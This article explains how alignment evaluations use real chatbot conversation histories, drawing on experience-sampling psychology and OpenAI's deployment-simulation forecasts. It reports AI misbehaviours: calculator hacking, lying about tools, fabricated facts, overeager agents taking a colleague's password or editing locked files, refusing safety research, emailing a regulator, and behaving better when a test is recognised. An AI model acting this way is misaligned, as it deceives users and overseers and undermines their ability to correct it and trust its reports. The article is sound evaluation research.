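# Testing AI alignment on real users' conversation histories, with lessons from experience sampling

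## Alignment tests, chat records and experience sampling

Companies that build AI chatbots test each new model before releasing it. Some tests measure ability, such as skill at mathematics or programming. Alignment evaluations check whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend, for example without deceiving or flattering users. Testers often write the prompts themselves or have another model write them. Some developers and academic researchers now take prompts from real people's conversations with a chatbot, and a few have followed the same people for weeks. Psychologists faced many of the problems this raises when they began sampling moments from people's daily lives in the 1970s, using a method they call experience sampling.

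### How an alignment evaluation works

The tester gives the model a prompt, and a grader labels the model's reply. The grader is usually a second language model instructed to look for one kind of misbehaviour. If it flags K replies out of N, the rate of misbehaviour is K/N.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or mirror their views. Cheng and colleagues built the test from a Reddit forum where people recount a dispute and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The model is given a post as its prompt and replies with advice, and a judge model decides whether the advice points to any wrongdoing by the poster. The models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 42% of the cases where Reddit's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

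Few misbehaviours are anywhere near that common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic and presents the step as a web search. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies in real use. At that rate, a random set of 1,000 prompts would produce no cases about 70% of the time. Grading errors also start to matter, because a grader that wrongly flagged one innocent reply in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms per 100,000 replies, compared with about 35 real cases.

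So testers have good reason to choose prompts that are likely to provoke the misbehaviour. This works well for stress-testing, where the aim is to see what a model does in a rare and dangerous situation, and Williams and colleagues want developers to keep doing it. But the usual evaluations have three weaknesses as estimates of how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

Alignment tests have narrow coverage. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that testers must know which harm they want to measure before they can build a test for it. Calculator hacking was a new behaviour in GPT-5.1, and a test suite built before it appeared would have had no grader for it.

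The prompts are also unrepresentative, sometimes on purpose and sometimes despite the testers' efforts. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares real chats between customers and a company's service chatbot with chats in which a simulator played the customer. The customer typed 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of the real chats, compared with 22.4% of the simulated ones. Only 0.1% of real customers typed 200 words or more, compared with 14.9% of simulated customers. Yet human annotators mistook 15 of 50 simulated chats for real ones, so a prompt can look plausible by itself even when the set it belongs to differs sharply from real use. The simulation was still useful, because the same variants performed best and worst in it as in real traffic.

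Finally, many test prompts are recognizable to models as tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified traditional test sets as evaluations almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real traffic.

### What a chat record contains

A chat record is the log that a chatbot service keeps of a conversation. It is divided into turns, each made up of a user's message and the model's reply. *WildChat* (2024), which describes a public collection of chats from two free chatbots, notes that each request to the model includes the whole conversation so far. A tester can therefore cut off a recorded conversation after any user message and use the text up to that point as a prompt.

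The visible text of a chat is often only part of the model's input. Most commercial services place a system prompt before the conversation, which contains standing instructions from the company that users do not normally see. The model may also have made tool calls, which are requests to other programs such as a search engine, and the results became part of its input. Many services now add a memory profile, a short summary of the user based on past chats. If the record lacks any of these, a tester who feeds the text to a new model is giving it somewhat different input from what the old model received.

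A record can also describe the circumstances of the chat, and public collections differ a good deal in what they include about them. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by chatbots in public use, describes the contents of two of the best-known collections, both of which came from free research or demonstration sites.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the conversation | yes | yes |
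| Model that replied | exact version | model name |
| Time | timestamp for each conversation | none |
| Link to the user | hashed IP address | none |
| Settings for randomness in the replies | for each message | none |

An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection, and hashing turns it into a code that stays the same for the same address without revealing it. Researchers can use this code to try to group WildChat's conversations into conversation histories, meaning one person's exchanges over days or weeks, in order and linked to that person. They can't assemble histories from LMSYS-Chat-1M because it has no such code.

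*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, tried to group conversations by user in a later WildChat release of several million conversations. It treated each hashed address as one user. To exclude shared networks, it dropped addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, and addresses with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations, leaving 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, or about 1.4 per supposed user. Some of these "users" are surely several people in one household or office. Others represent only some of one person's conversations, since the WildChat team noticed that some users' addresses changed even in the middle of a conversation. The paper presents its user-level results with caution.

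The more reliable way to get a history is to recruit people and ask them to sign in. Jain and colleagues recruited US college students to use a study chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The 38 students in the final analysis sent 90 queries each on average, spread over 10 different days. Their histories averaged 34,416 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Jain and colleagues report that the average WildChat interaction has 2.5 turns per user.

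Even a complete history may differ from what the model received. In the student study, all the queries formed one continuous conversation, and the model received all of it with each new message. On a commercial service, people usually open a new chat for each topic, so the model may have information from earlier chats only through the memory profile, or not at all.

### How experience sampling began

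Psychologists at first had two ways to study daily life, both unsatisfactory. They could send an observer, who could hardly follow an adult into the bedroom or the car without changing what happened there. Or they could use a questionnaire to ask people how they had felt over the past week or month, but memory distorts the answers. Beute, de Kort and IJsselsteijn (2016), in *Restoration in Its Natural Context*, list some of the reasons: a person's present mood affects what they recall, and they remember striking events better than ordinary ones.

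In the 1970s Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, Reed Larson and Suzanne Prescott asked people about the present moment instead. They gave electronic pagers to 25 adolescents, who reported what they were doing and how they felt whenever the pager beeped. Over a normal week this produced 753 reports. Larson and Csikszentmihalyi described the method in full in 1983. In their standard version, the pager went off at one random moment in every two-hour block between eight in the morning and ten at night, for a week. At each signal the participant filled in a short form about where they were, who they were with, what they were thinking about and their mood.

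They illustrated it with a high-school student they called Lorraine. Midway through her week, Lorraine learned that she could not spend her first college year in Spain, as she had planned. In the 75 minutes between two reports, she went from very happy to very sad and very angry. For the rest of the week, her mood was good in company and low when she was alone or in class. A questionnaire on the Sunday would probably have recorded her disappointment, but is much less likely to have recorded how it came and went depending on who she was with.

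Repeated reports also let researchers compare a person with themselves at other moments, whereas a single questionnaire only lets them compare different people. The two comparisons can give different results. Beute and colleagues cite a study of people with medically unexplained symptoms. Stress made the symptoms worse for some participants, as is generally believed, but for others the relation was reversed or absent.

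### What a typical study looks like

Experience sampling is now routine, and researchers in medicine often call it ecological momentary assessment. The largest overview under that name is a meta-analysis by Wrzus and Neubauer (2022), *Ecological momentary assessment*. According to *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*, it pooled results from 477 articles, and most studies prompted people six times a day for seven days. More recent studies run slightly longer. Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis*, reviewed 162 studies from 2024 and early 2025 and found medians of 10 days, five prompts a day and 123 people in the final analysis. The studies ranged from four to 90 days and from two to 21 prompts a day. Smartphones have largely replaced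 pagers and paper.

Experience sampling is fairly demanding for participants. In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length*, a study by Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, 163 Belgian students each had a 20-minute briefing and took home a study phone. For 14 days the phone beeped three, six or nine times a day between 9:00 and 22:30. After each beep, the student had 90 seconds to start a questionnaire of 30 or 60 items before it disappeared. At the end the researchers paid each student between 40 and 80 euros in vouchers, or less if the student had answered under a third of the beeps.

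### Recording behaviour instead of asking about it

Experience sampling shortens the gap between an event and the report of it, but it still depends on what people are able and willing to report. The Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR) records short clips of sound instead of asking people for reports. *The Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* (Mehl, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2001) describes the original device, a small tape recorder that participants wore for two to four days. It recorded for 30 seconds every 12 minutes, or about 4% of the time. Today the EAR is a phone app. The wearer knows roughly how often it records but not when. In one EAR study, *Associations between psychometrically assessed life history strategy and daily behavior*, participants could listen to their clips in private and delete any before the researchers heard them.

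The researchers get snippets of ambient sound, such as conversation, a television or a sigh. They code these for how much a person talks, with whom and about what. The results do not always match what people believe about themselves. Mehl, in *The Sounds of Social Life*, reports that Americans rated themselves as more talkative than Mexicans rated themselves, but the recordings showed that the Americans spent almost 10% less time talking.

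### Two parties under observation

A chat record is more like the EAR than the pager, because it captures what the person typed, word for word, without interrupting them. Within its narrow domain, it is also far more complete than the EAR, since it contains every turn of a conversation, while the EAR records only half a minute in every twelve.

Larson and Csikszentmihalyi wanted to learn about Lorraine. Someone who used her chats for an alignment evaluation would instead want to learn about a model, and her messages would be the test questions. The tester could give the same message to five models, or to one model a hundred times, whereas the psychologists could not have Lorraine live through that Wednesday again in different company.

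It also leaves out information that experience sampling would have collected. A transcript does not normally show whether the user believed the advice, or what they did after closing the window. Jain and colleagues could not tell from two weeks of chats whether a model's explanations of political topics leaned towards each student's own views, so they asked the students to rate the explanations in a survey afterwards.

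In a recorded chat, what the user types in the fifth turn depends on what the original model wrote in the fourth, so the test prompts are partly shaped by a model that the tester may have no interest in. Observation can also distort both the prompts and the replies. A user who knows that researchers will read the chat may leave out a question about a divorce, and a model that recognises a test may answer more carefully than usual.

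## What ecological validity means for a test of a model

The ecological validity of a test is the degree to which its result holds when people use the model. Suppose a grader flags 2% of a model's replies as flattery in a test. If the same grader would also flag about 2% of the model's replies to its users, the test has high ecological validity as a measure of flattery. Taking the prompts from real people is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Psychologists have argued about the term for decades, partly because it originally meant something else.

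### Brunswik's two ideas

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s for how well a cue predicts something that a person cannot observe directly. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, give the example of a judge deciding on bail, who has to predict whether the defendant would abscond from cues such as ties to the community or the seriousness of the charge. The ecological validity of a cue is its correlation, over many cases, with whether defendants did abscond. A cue is useless to the judge if this correlation is near zero and an almost perfect guide if it is near 1 or −1.

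Brunswik's original sense applies to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, its reasoning relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Those cues had high ecological validity in Brunswik's sense because they strongly predicted that a conversation was a test. For the same reason, they may have made the tests less ecologically valid in the modern sense.

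Representative design was Brunswik's separate idea that experiments should sample situations as well as people. He complained that psychologists sampled people carefully but then generalised freely from a few situations they had made up. In a study he published in 1944, an experimenter followed a student through her ordinary routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the object. This produced 180 situations that no psychologist had chosen. Beute and colleagues count the study among the forerunners of experience sampling.

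The standard alternative was systematic design, in which the researcher varies one or a few things and holds everything else constant. Its strength is internal validity, meaning confidence that what the researcher varied caused the change in behaviour. Brunswik objected that researchers who combine every level of every variable create situations that could never occur, and lose the combinations that normally do.

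He admitted a weakness in his method. A sample can only represent a defined population of situations, and he had not defined one precisely for the 1944 study.

### How the term came to mean "like real life"

Later psychologists treated the two ideas as one and began to call an experiment ecologically valid if it resembled everyday life. Some researchers still do this. *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology*, a review of research up to 2025, found that 10 studies, about one in seven, used "ecological" mainly to mean relevant to the real world.

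Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, argue that this loose sense is empty unless researchers say which conditions they have in mind. They use a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century as an example. Edward Thorndike put hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch, and timed their escapes. A critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything concretely unsuitable about them. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike. They would like psychologists to name the situation they are studying, such as attention to other people while baking a cake together or sitting in a waiting room, instead of calling it "real-world" attention.

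The same discipline is useful for chatbots. The complaint that "these prompts are unrealistic" is hard to check or act on. The wordiness of the simulated customers in *Screen Before You Serve* is a more specific fault, but whether it matters depends on what is being tested. It apparently did not spoil the comparison between versions of the chatbot, but it might matter a great deal in a test of how a model handles vague requests.

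Ecological validity is easily confused with external validity, construct validity and surface realism. External validity is whether a result carries over to other people, tasks or situations, and ecological validity is the part of it that concerns the conditions of use. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, explains that a model that does well on a valid test of intelligence should in some sense be intelligent. Surface realism is only whether a prompt looks genuine.

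The sycophancy test built from Reddit posts has plenty of surface realism, because the posts are genuine, but that doesn't guarantee construct or ecological validity. Its construct validity depends on whether a model that finds no fault with the poster is flattering them or just disagrees with Reddit's readers. Its ecological validity depends on, among other things, whether people describe a quarrel to a chatbot the same way they would to a forum of strangers.

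### Four parts of a model test

To follow Holleman and colleagues' advice, researchers need to say which conditions of use a test has to match. For a language model, these conditions fall into four groups.

The inputs are the messages the model receives, including earlier turns of the conversation. Both the content of each message and the mix of messages matter. If half the prompts in a test concern medicine, the results will be misleading for a chatbot whose users mostly want help with emails.

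The surrounding system is everything else that shapes the reply, such as the system prompt, the memory profile and the tools. It is hard to copy. In *Screen Before You Serve*, a service chatbot's developers replaced the tools that change customers' accounts with stand-ins that returned plausible responses, so they could not test delays, stored information or the side effects of the chatbot's actions.

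Ecological validity also depends on what the model believes about its situation, where "belief" is shorthand for whatever leads it to respond as if it were in a test or in real use. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner similarly defined ecological validity as the extent to which the environment a subject experiences has the properties the investigator assumes it has. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate two sources of suspicion. A model may notice that the environment is fake, for instance because a tool returns an odd result, or it may find the task itself strange. They point out that suspicion of the task does little harm if users bring the same tasks, because the model would be just as suspicious in real use.

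The final element is the outcome, which is what the grader looks for and where it looks. A grader that reads only the model's last reply cannot detect that the model gradually gave in to the user over ten turns.

### Do real conversations make a test more valid?

The case for testing on recorded conversations rests on five premises:

1. How often a model misbehaves depends on the situations it meets.
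2. Recorded conversations represent the situations it will meet in use.
3. The test reproduces the surrounding system closely enough.
4. The model responds to a recorded conversation as it would to a live one.
5. The grader picks out the behaviour that matters.

If all five conditions hold, the rate of misbehaviour in the test should be close to the rate in use. The weaker claim that recorded conversations are better than invented ones requires only that they meet some of these conditions better and the rest no worse.

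There is good evidence that the situation affects how a model behaves. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real sessions between programmers and a coding assistant and cut each one off partway. A second model then continued the session, playing the user and writing the results of tool calls, and steered it towards one of three situations. In the first, the assistant's own password failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file. In the second, the assistant needed to edit a locked file. In the third, the user only asked questions and never requested a change. Across three models, the share of sessions in which the assistant overstepped ranged from 1% to 94%. On a ten-point scale of overeagerness, moving a model from its mildest to its worst situation changed its average score by 0.47 to 0.67 points, while two models in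 the same situation differed by at most 0.43.

The rate of misbehaviour in use can therefore be written as a sum over situations:

r = Σ p(s) × m(s)

Here p(s) is how often situation s arises, and m(s) is how often the model misbehaves in that situation. Real conversations are useful because they supply p(s), so no one has to guess it.

Whether recorded conversations supply the right p(s) depends on the population they come from, a difficulty Brunswik also faced. Williams and colleagues used conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so their rates hold best for the remaining people and uses. New features also lead to requests that older conversations don't contain. Over a few months, though, the drift seems tolerable. If everything else in their test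 had matched real use, relying on conversations from an earlier model would have made their worst GPT-5.4 estimate off by a factor of about 2.5.

The surrounding system is the weakest point. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. A transcript alone cannot remove these differences, because it records the results of the old model's tool calls, and a new model may make different calls. Running an unreleased model on live systems to get realistic results could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

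Models seem to treat real conversations less like tests. In Lim and Neo's 900 continued sessions, no model stated outright that it was in a test, and five wrote something a judge marked as possible suspicion. The judge also marked one of the 100 untouched sessions this way. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal inside six models that separated test prompts from real ones, and found that it correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with what the models wrote about being tested. That signal is also open to doubt, since *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such measurements respond overwhelmingly to the format of benchmark questions.

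It is also unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the model was being evaluated reduced this bias in almost all the models and nearly eliminated it in Claude Opus 4.7. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added thoughts about being tested to models' reasoning, or removed them, and the answers changed little, if at all. So using real conversations probably helps, more for some models and behaviours than others.

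Using real conversations in a test does not improve how replies are graded. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined what existing benchmarks score. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million logged chats and includes histories of up to five turns, but it grades a single reply against a checklist. It gives no credit for asking a useful question or repairing a misunderstanding. They conclude that how a benchmark is built determines what it measures, wherever the data come from.

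Recorded conversations therefore have an advantage in their inputs and probably in the model's beliefs. The stronger claim that the measured rate will match the rate in use requires separate work on the tools and the grader.

### Three hard cases

A prompt that a real user typed in 2023 may still be a poor sample of how people use a model in 2026. People now ask chatbots to run searches, edit files and carry out long tasks, which a text-only chatbot in 2023 could not do. How much this matters depends on the behaviour being tested. An old prompt may work well for testing whether a model flatters a writer about a poem, but it can't test what the model does when a search fails. Williams and colleagues found that old public chats still gave a rough guide to misbehaviour rates, though a worse one than recent traffic.

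The opposite problem is that an invented prompt can look real but describe an unusual situation. Lim and Neo had a judge compare each session with a different real one and pick the more realistic of the two. The judge picked their half-invented sessions 42% of the time, the real sessions these came from 43% of the time, and scenarios that a model wrote from scratch 29% of the time. But the researchers chose the situations, so they measured m(s) and not r. A model that takes a colleague's password in 5% of such sessions does not do so in 5% of all programming sessions, because it is unusual for a password to fail while another is available.

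Invented material can represent real use if its mix of tasks comes from real use. Souly and colleagues summarised tasks that staff at the UK AI Security Institute had given to Claude Code, a coding assistant, and had a model simulate new sessions on the same tasks. Most of the models they tested could not tell the new sessions from the originals better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, had defended a similar approach decades earlier. He accepted situations constructed in the laboratory as long as their cues had the same range, frequency and correlations as in the outside world. On this view, the set must have the right properties, and using real records is one way to get them.

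The third case is a catastrophe that almost never occurs in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Even if all five premises held, a random sample of a million conversations would contain no such failure about 90% of the time. The test would have excellent ecological validity as an estimate of common misbehaviour but would reveal nothing about the event that mattered most. A stress test can estimate m(s) for the dangerous situation, but not p(s).

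### Can a test of the model alone show that a deployed system is aligned?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a model's weights alone do not determine how it behaves once deployed. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. S is the scaffolding around the model, such as the system prompt, memory and tools. C is the context, meaning who the users are, what they are doing and who oversees the work. They imagine two medical systems built on the same model. The first passes each question straight to the model, and the second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. When asked about a drug interaction, the first answers immediately and the second requests more information. Since the weights are identical, measuring them alone could not tell the two systems apart.

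In a small experiment, three models answered medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts. Two raters, who did not know which prompt the model had received, scored how well each reply helped the user check it, on a scale from 0 to 2. These are the average scores for 12 underspecified questions under two of the prompts.

| | Plain chatbot | Instructed to help the user check the answer |
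|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

A comparison of the plain chatbots would have favored Llama, but Claude was the better choice for anyone planning to add the instruction. Twelve questions are too few to conclude much from Llama's decline, but Claude's rise is clear. The survey of benchmarks is less persuasive. None of the 16 scored whether replies help users check them, but the list includes tests of knowledge and reasoning that were not designed to measure this.

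The logical argument is sound, and it applies equally to a test on real conversations that leaves out the system prompt. But tests of the model are still informative. If a model deceives users under every system prompt tried, testers have good reason to expect deception under the next one. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that such tests are useful for what they measure, and mainly ask testers to report the scaffolding and context and limit their claims accordingly.

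Controlled stress tests are still useful because they can separate causes that are mixed together in ordinary traffic. Souly and colleagues had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they could have sabotaged safety research. They varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the model was helping to change itself, and whether it worked alone. They found no sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help, generally because of the purpose of the research. That would be hard to establish from ordinary logs, where certain purposes tend to go with certain kinds of work.

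Making a stress test more realistic can also change what it finds. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a model revise simulated scenarios until they looked more like real use. GPT-5.5 did fewer worrying things in the revised scenarios, largely because they no longer contained the blatant wrongdoing that had led it to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did more. It went along with harmful requests inside routine work, though it had refused the same kind of harm when the scenario made it obvious. The revisions changed the requests as well as their realism, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the models being less suspicious that they were being tested. When the researchers spent the same computing power on longer audits with more attempts,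 they found more worrying behaviour, though in less realistic scenarios. They favour longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, and realistic scenarios where models might be behaving well only because they recognise a test.

That possibility makes good behavior in a test harder to interpret than bad behavior. The models Souly and colleagues tested could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked. If one had sabotaged the research anyway, its developers would have learned something important. None did, so the models may be trustworthy in that situation, or they may have behaved well because the situation looked like a test.

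## Replaying real conversations with a new model

The most direct way to find out whether a test has ecological validity is to use it to forecast how often a model will misbehave, then release the model and measure how often it does. OpenAI can do this because it has both the unreleased models and its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. They replay recent ChatGPT conversations with a soon-to-be-released model, use the share of bad replies as a forecast, and compare it with the real rate in the weeks after release.

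### From a recorded chat to a forecast

The researchers start with recent conversations between users and the current model. They pick user messages at random, giving each eligible message the same chance. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest, starting with the old model's reply.

The new model then writes the next reply under conditions as close to the live product as possible. It writes only one reply because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

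Next, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Ordinary graders can't find these, because each checks for one known fault. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a related search of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Judge models picked out conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user's complaint that a spreadsheet macro had deleted all their data revealed that the model had guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous request. A replay lacks such clues, because no user answers the new reply.

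If the audit finds something new, the researchers write a grader for it. They then freeze the instructions for all the graders and use the share of replies each grader flags as the forecast.

After the new model is released, the researchers run the frozen graders on its real conversations. They check whether they left an important kind of misbehaviour off their list, whether they correctly forecast if each known kind would become more or less common, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones.

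Freezing the graders is essential because a stricter grader would raise the measured rate even if the model behaved the same. But even with frozen graders, a forecast can correctly predict the number of flags after release and still be wrong about the number of invented facts, because a grader that misses half of them will do so both before and after release.

### Measuring the error

Williams and colleagues write r_c(X → Y) for the rate of misbehaviour c when model X replies to prefixes from conversations with model Y, and r_c(X) for the rate when people actually use X. For example, they use r_c(5.4 → 5.2), measured by having GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations, to forecast r_c(5.4).

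They measure the distance between two rates by dividing the larger by the smaller:

symmetric multiplicative error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

For harassment, the forecast was 36.5 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 63.4. The error is the larger rate divided by the smaller, which is about 1.7 here and would be 1 for a perfect forecast.

Ratios measure forecast errors for rare events better than differences do. A forecast of 1 case when the truth is 10 misses most of the cases, while a forecast of 101 when the truth is 110 is nearly right, though both are off by 9. But a count of zero makes the ratio infinite, so the researchers replace the raw rate K/N (K cases in N replies) with (K + ½)/(N + 1). No cases in 100,000 replies then becomes about 0.5 per 100,000. If the real rate were 2 per 100,000, the error would be a factor of about 4. At such low rates much of the error is due to chance,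 and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### How the trial worked

Williams and colleagues tried the method on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, more than half of them with GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The GPT-5.4 test covered 20 categories. Eleven were for content that OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were for misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results, and included one for reasoning in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated. GPT-5 graded the replies. For the misalignment categories, it also read GPT-5.4's reasoning, since a deliberate false statement and an honest mistake can look the same in the reply.

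The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts. The team did not make all of these before the release, whereas a developer deciding whether to release a model would have to.

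The researchers compared the forecasts with two baselines. The first assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The second used OpenAI's existing test on "challenging prompts", real prompts chosen because they had led earlier models to misbehave. These exist for only nine of the 20 categories, all of them disallowed content. Error rates on such prompts are far higher than in ordinary use, so the researchers converted them into estimates of real rates. For each category, they fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, between the test results and the real rates of the three earlier models. This baseline is rather fragile, because a line through three points can easily be wrong. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, which led to an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, when the real rate was 11.4.

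### What the forecasts got right

Across the three forecast releases and 20 categories, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast was typically about 1.5 times the real rate or two thirds of it.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release. Any method that captures these differences will have a high correlation. In the rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

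Predicting the direction of change is a harder test, and more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. In the nine categories with challenging prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes that large.

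Part of the gap comes from extremism, where the challenging prompts drew no unsafe replies from any model and so missed every change. Without that category, the simulation predicted 9 of the 10 large changes correctly and the challenging prompts predicted 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. These results are good evidence that replay detects large changes, but not that it detects them much better than a challenging test that still provokes some failures.

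The best single result was for what the researchers call lying about tools, where the model misstates or invents what a tool returned. GPT-5.2 did this 65 times per 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198.2, and the actual rate was 206.8. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about three.

### New kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the four releases. This was calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 passed off arithmetic as a web search. Their audit detected it in replies that GPT-5.1 wrote to prefixes from GPT-5's conversations. The prefixes did not need to contain the behaviour, because it came from the new model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 did the same thing at a similar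 rate when it replied to public chats from 2023 and 2024.

This is an advantage over a fixed set of tests, but the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit. It was also relatively common, so finding it is little evidence that the audit would catch something rarer or better hidden.

For GPT-5.4, they predicted more formally that real traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. Anything that common should appear about 20 times in a sample of about 700,000. The calculation assumes that the audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times. The audit found nothing new, as predicted. But finding ten examples of an unknown fault among 700,000 conversations is difficult, and calculator hacking is the only evidence that the audit can do anything like it.

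### Where the forecasts failed

These six categories show how uneven the GPT-5.4 forecasts were. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
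| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method failed worst on calculator hacking, where its forecast was 21 times too low. A developer relying on it would have thought the problem had almost disappeared, when it had tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Their formal tests scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood. If the forecast is p and the graders flag K of N real replies, the score per reply is

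−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the observed count is less surprising under the forecast. The researchers averaged the difference in score between two methods over all the categories. The p-value is how often an average at least as good for the simulation would arise if the sign of each difference were random.

| p-value for the simulation | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against challenging prompts |
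|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The comparison with GPT-5.2's rates was the main test, and the simulation did not pass it at any stage. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. That average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. Excluding fabricated facts puts the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools puts it much further behind. The result therefore shows no overall gain from replay on this release, but it does not show that replay is worse than assuming no change.

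Williams and colleagues corrected errors in their analysis. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. They had also made a programming error that weakened the challenging-prompts estimates. Fixing it cut the number of categories in which the simulation scored better from eight out of nine to six. The final p-value of 0.047 is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but they say nobody should treat it as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the real rates.

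They attribute the weak overall result to GPT-5.4's similarity to GPT-5.2 in many categories. When a category's rate doesn't change, the last release's rate is an almost impossible prediction to beat, and any constant bias in the replay adds to its error. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully justify relying on the forecasts. At least 8 wins out of 11 would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Before release, nobody knows which categories will change, so a developer can't trust the simulation only for those. The stronger argument for replay is that the last release's rates can never predict a change, however accurate they are on average. A developer might reasonably use those rates as the starting estimate and investigate if the replay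 differs greatly from them.

### Separating the two sources of error

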